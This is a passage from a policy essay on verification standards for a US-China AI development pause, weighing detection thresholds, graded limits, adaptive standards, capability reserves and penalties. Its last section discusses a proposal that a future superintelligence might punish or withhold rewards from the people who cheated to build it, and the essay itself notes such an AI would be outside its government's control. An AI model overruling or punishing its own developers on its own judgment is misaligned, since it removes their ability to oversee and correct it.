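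The journalist Ron Suskind reported that in 2001 Vice President Dick Cheney discussed a one percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, and said the government had to treat it as a certainty in its response. Applied to AI, this worst-case rule would raise *d* from 1 percent to 100 percent and the detection requirement from 55 to 99.5 percent. If applied with complete consistency, the rule would also give no reason to prefer a strict agreement to a looser one or none, because under any of them the rival could cheat unnoticed with a decisive result.

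Precaution, a more moderate idea, means acting against a serious danger without waiting for proof. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies it to superintelligence. Because nobody knows how much further progress would produce such a system, the draft would forbid activities that materially advance towards one. This is reasonable if the harm is irreversible and everyone bears it. Precaution is harder to apply to rivalry between states, where signing an agreement and refusing to sign can each lead to disaster. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly argued that strong forms of precaution forbid every course of action, including the precautions themselves.

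Expected-value reasoning can go wrong when a huge stake is multiplied by a tiny probability. Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) imagines an unarmed mugger who asks for a man's wallet and promises him an astronomical reward in return. However little the man believes this, the mugger can raise the reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. The protection test has the same weakness. If someone sets *D* at a billion, a one-in-a-million chance of a decisive outcome is enough to require 99.5 percent detection. An opponent could respond by citing an equally small chance that intrusive inspections would start a nuclear war, and neither side would have evidence for its number.

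This is a good objection to arguments that rely on tiny probabilities, but a *d* of 1 or 10 percent is not tiny. Governments prepare for floods and wars at such odds. The objection applies when people keep raising *D* to make up for having no plausible account of how the harm would happen, not whenever *D* is very large. A sensible compromise is to use expected values for probabilities supported by some evidence, publish the range of *d* that experts defend, and check whether the preferred agreement changes within that range.

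### Stricter detection for larger runs

The standard can vary with the size of the violation. Suppose a hidden run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations has a 0.1 percent chance of being decisive, one of 10<sup>26</sup> a 1 percent chance and one of 10<sup>27</sup> a 10 percent chance. With the other assumptions unchanged, the smallest run would not need to be detected, the middle one would need a 55 percent chance of detection and the largest a 95 percent chance. Larger runs are also easier to detect because they need more chips or more time. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is graded in this way, although its limits are far lower.

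Grading also makes better use of scarce inspectors. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a data-protection auditor who checks 8 of 20 controls and recognises a fault 80 percent of the time has a 32 percent chance of catching any given fault in one audit, and 69 percent over three annual audits. The study recommends better targeting over more auditors. If AI inspectors with the same recognition rate could visit 8 of 20 sites, but could rule out ten as too small to matter, they would have a 64 percent chance of catching a violation at one of the other ten in the first round.

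A state that cheats might choose whichever size of training run monitors watch least. That is acceptable only if smaller runs do less harm and inspectors would notice a state combining several of them. A better training method could also make a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations as dangerous as one of 10<sup>27</sup> used to be. The required chance of detection at that size would then rise from 55 to 95 percent, even though nobody had changed the treaty.

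### Standards that change with the evidence

The parties would therefore need to revise the standard. Gan shows that a fixed deadline can fail even if AI methods don't improve, because the number of chips keeps growing during a pause and a later violator can catch up faster. In the main example, a follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. One that starts a year into the pause needs 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. A one-year detection deadline is adequate at first, but by the second year inspectors could meet it after the follower has already overtaken the leader.

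The monitoring needed to deter cheating roughly doubles over those two years. After about 19 months it costs more than either country gains from cooperating, so both would refuse to pay. Halving the cost of monitoring postpones that point to about 32 months. A verified promise by both countries to do equal amounts of safety research postpones it to about 25 months, because it makes the pause more valuable. A standard that tightens on a schedule therefore needs cheaper monitoring.

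Evidence about decisiveness should change the standard too. Suppose the parties start with a *d* of 10 percent and agree on an experiment whose positive result is three times as likely if a hidden run would be decisive. A positive result raises *d* to 25 percent and the required detection from 95 to 98 percent. A negative result that is three times as likely if a run would not be decisive lowers *d* to about 4 percent and the requirement to 86 percent. Experiments might measure whether AI research speeds up on a fixed stock of chips, or whether defenders with older models can hold off attackers with newer ones.

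Wagman proposes a pact built on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require the two countries to trust each other. The hard part is agreeing that a warning sign has appeared. Chinese and Western researchers can at least work on such questions together, as they did in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). But a government that had just discovered a powerful feedback loop would have every reason to hide it. It would be safer for the standard to tighten automatically unless both sides agree that the evidence allows it to stay as it is, though even that would protect only against danger that both sides can see.

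### A permitted reserve of capability

An agreement could make a missed violation less decisive instead of improving detection. In the protection test, reducing *d* from 10 to 1 percent lowers the required detection from 95 to 55 percent, just as learning that the danger was always that small would. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips that could help enforce agreements, similarly looks for stability in the kind of agreement under which defecting first would least increase a state's chance of winning the race.

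One kind of reserve is the ability to restart quickly, with chips, staff and plans kept ready. This readiness allows a longer pause. In Gan's main example, the pause can last about 19 months if the honest country can restart at once, 15 if restarting takes a month and 11 if it takes two.

A more ambitious reserve would be a lawful project that stays ahead of anything a cheat could build. Goldstein and Salib propose that the United States and China jointly back the world's best AI lab. Their main aim is to avoid a race whose loser could face annihilation, but such a lab would also help with verification. A secret project would have to overtake a better-equipped lab whose results both governments shared, and any lead it gained would be short.

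Reserves have two drawbacks. The chips and staff that let an honest state restart quickly would also help a dishonest one break out. And if the reserve brings the two countries level, neither has a lead to protect it. Gan finds that a follower six months behind, but with as many chips as the leader, catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Between complete equals, a pause works only if a cheat would need a long lead to win. In Gan's example, such a pause could last about a year if a decisive lead takes 12 months of progress, but could not begin if six months were enough. A joint lab that kept advancing would avoid some of this, because a cheat would have to advance faster than the lab to get ahead. It would not suit a government that thinks any such lab might lose control of what it builds.

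### Heavier penalties

Raising the penalty from 10 to 100 lowered the required detection from 91 to 50 percent, without extra inspectors. Existing proposals contain some severe penalties. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement lists sanctions and asset restrictions and, if these fail, narrow cyber or military operations against facilities that are developing superintelligence. Salib wants the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get China to accept a mutual deal. Washington could use the same threat to enforce a deal, but only if it had not already throttled that trade.

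Penalties work only if the injured state would carry them out, and the threat of resuming a race becomes less reliable as both sides come to see the race as more dangerous. In Gan's main example, the threat to restart development is credible because the honest country recovers more by returning to the race than it risks. But in a version where a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leading country would rather stay paused than answer a violation, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible only after about six months, when safety research has made a race more survivable.

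Heavy penalties can also lead to less inspection. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) mentions this result from the theory of inspections, which is called the paradox of penalties. When inspectors choose their own level of effort, they inspect less as the penalty rises, and the rate of violations depends on the inspectors' incentives. An agreement that raised its penalties would therefore need to fix a minimum level of inspection. It would also need a careful procedure for false alarms, since a 5 percent chance of a wrongful penalty of 100 is the same expected loss for an honest state as a 50 percent chance of a wrongful penalty of 10.

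None of these penalties would deter a state that expected to become too powerful to punish. *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) suggests letting the cheat's own AI enforce the agreement. Governments and companies would declare publicly that anyone who defects should lose more than they gained. A future superintelligence that shared human values would know about this declaration, probably from its training data. It could then withhold rewards from the people who had broken their word to build it, or punish them.

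If this worked, winning would no longer make a cheat safe. Suppose *G* and *S* are both 100, and the cheat sees a 30 percent chance that its AI would take away the gain and impose the penalty. Success is then worth 40 to it instead of 100, and the detection probability needed to deter it falls from 50 to 29 percent. The declaration would be easy to make and would need no inspectors.

But a cheating government would choose how to train the system, and might make it loyal only to its makers. Manheim accepts that such an AI might ignore earlier promises, but argues that building one would be self-defeating because nobody could trust it. This would not persuade leaders who are confident they can control their AI, and they are the ones most likely to cheat. An AI that overruled its government would also be out of that government's control, which many supporters of an agreement want to prevent.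 Manheim says only that the declaration would shift incentives "at least marginally", and a government should not lower its detection standard in return for that.
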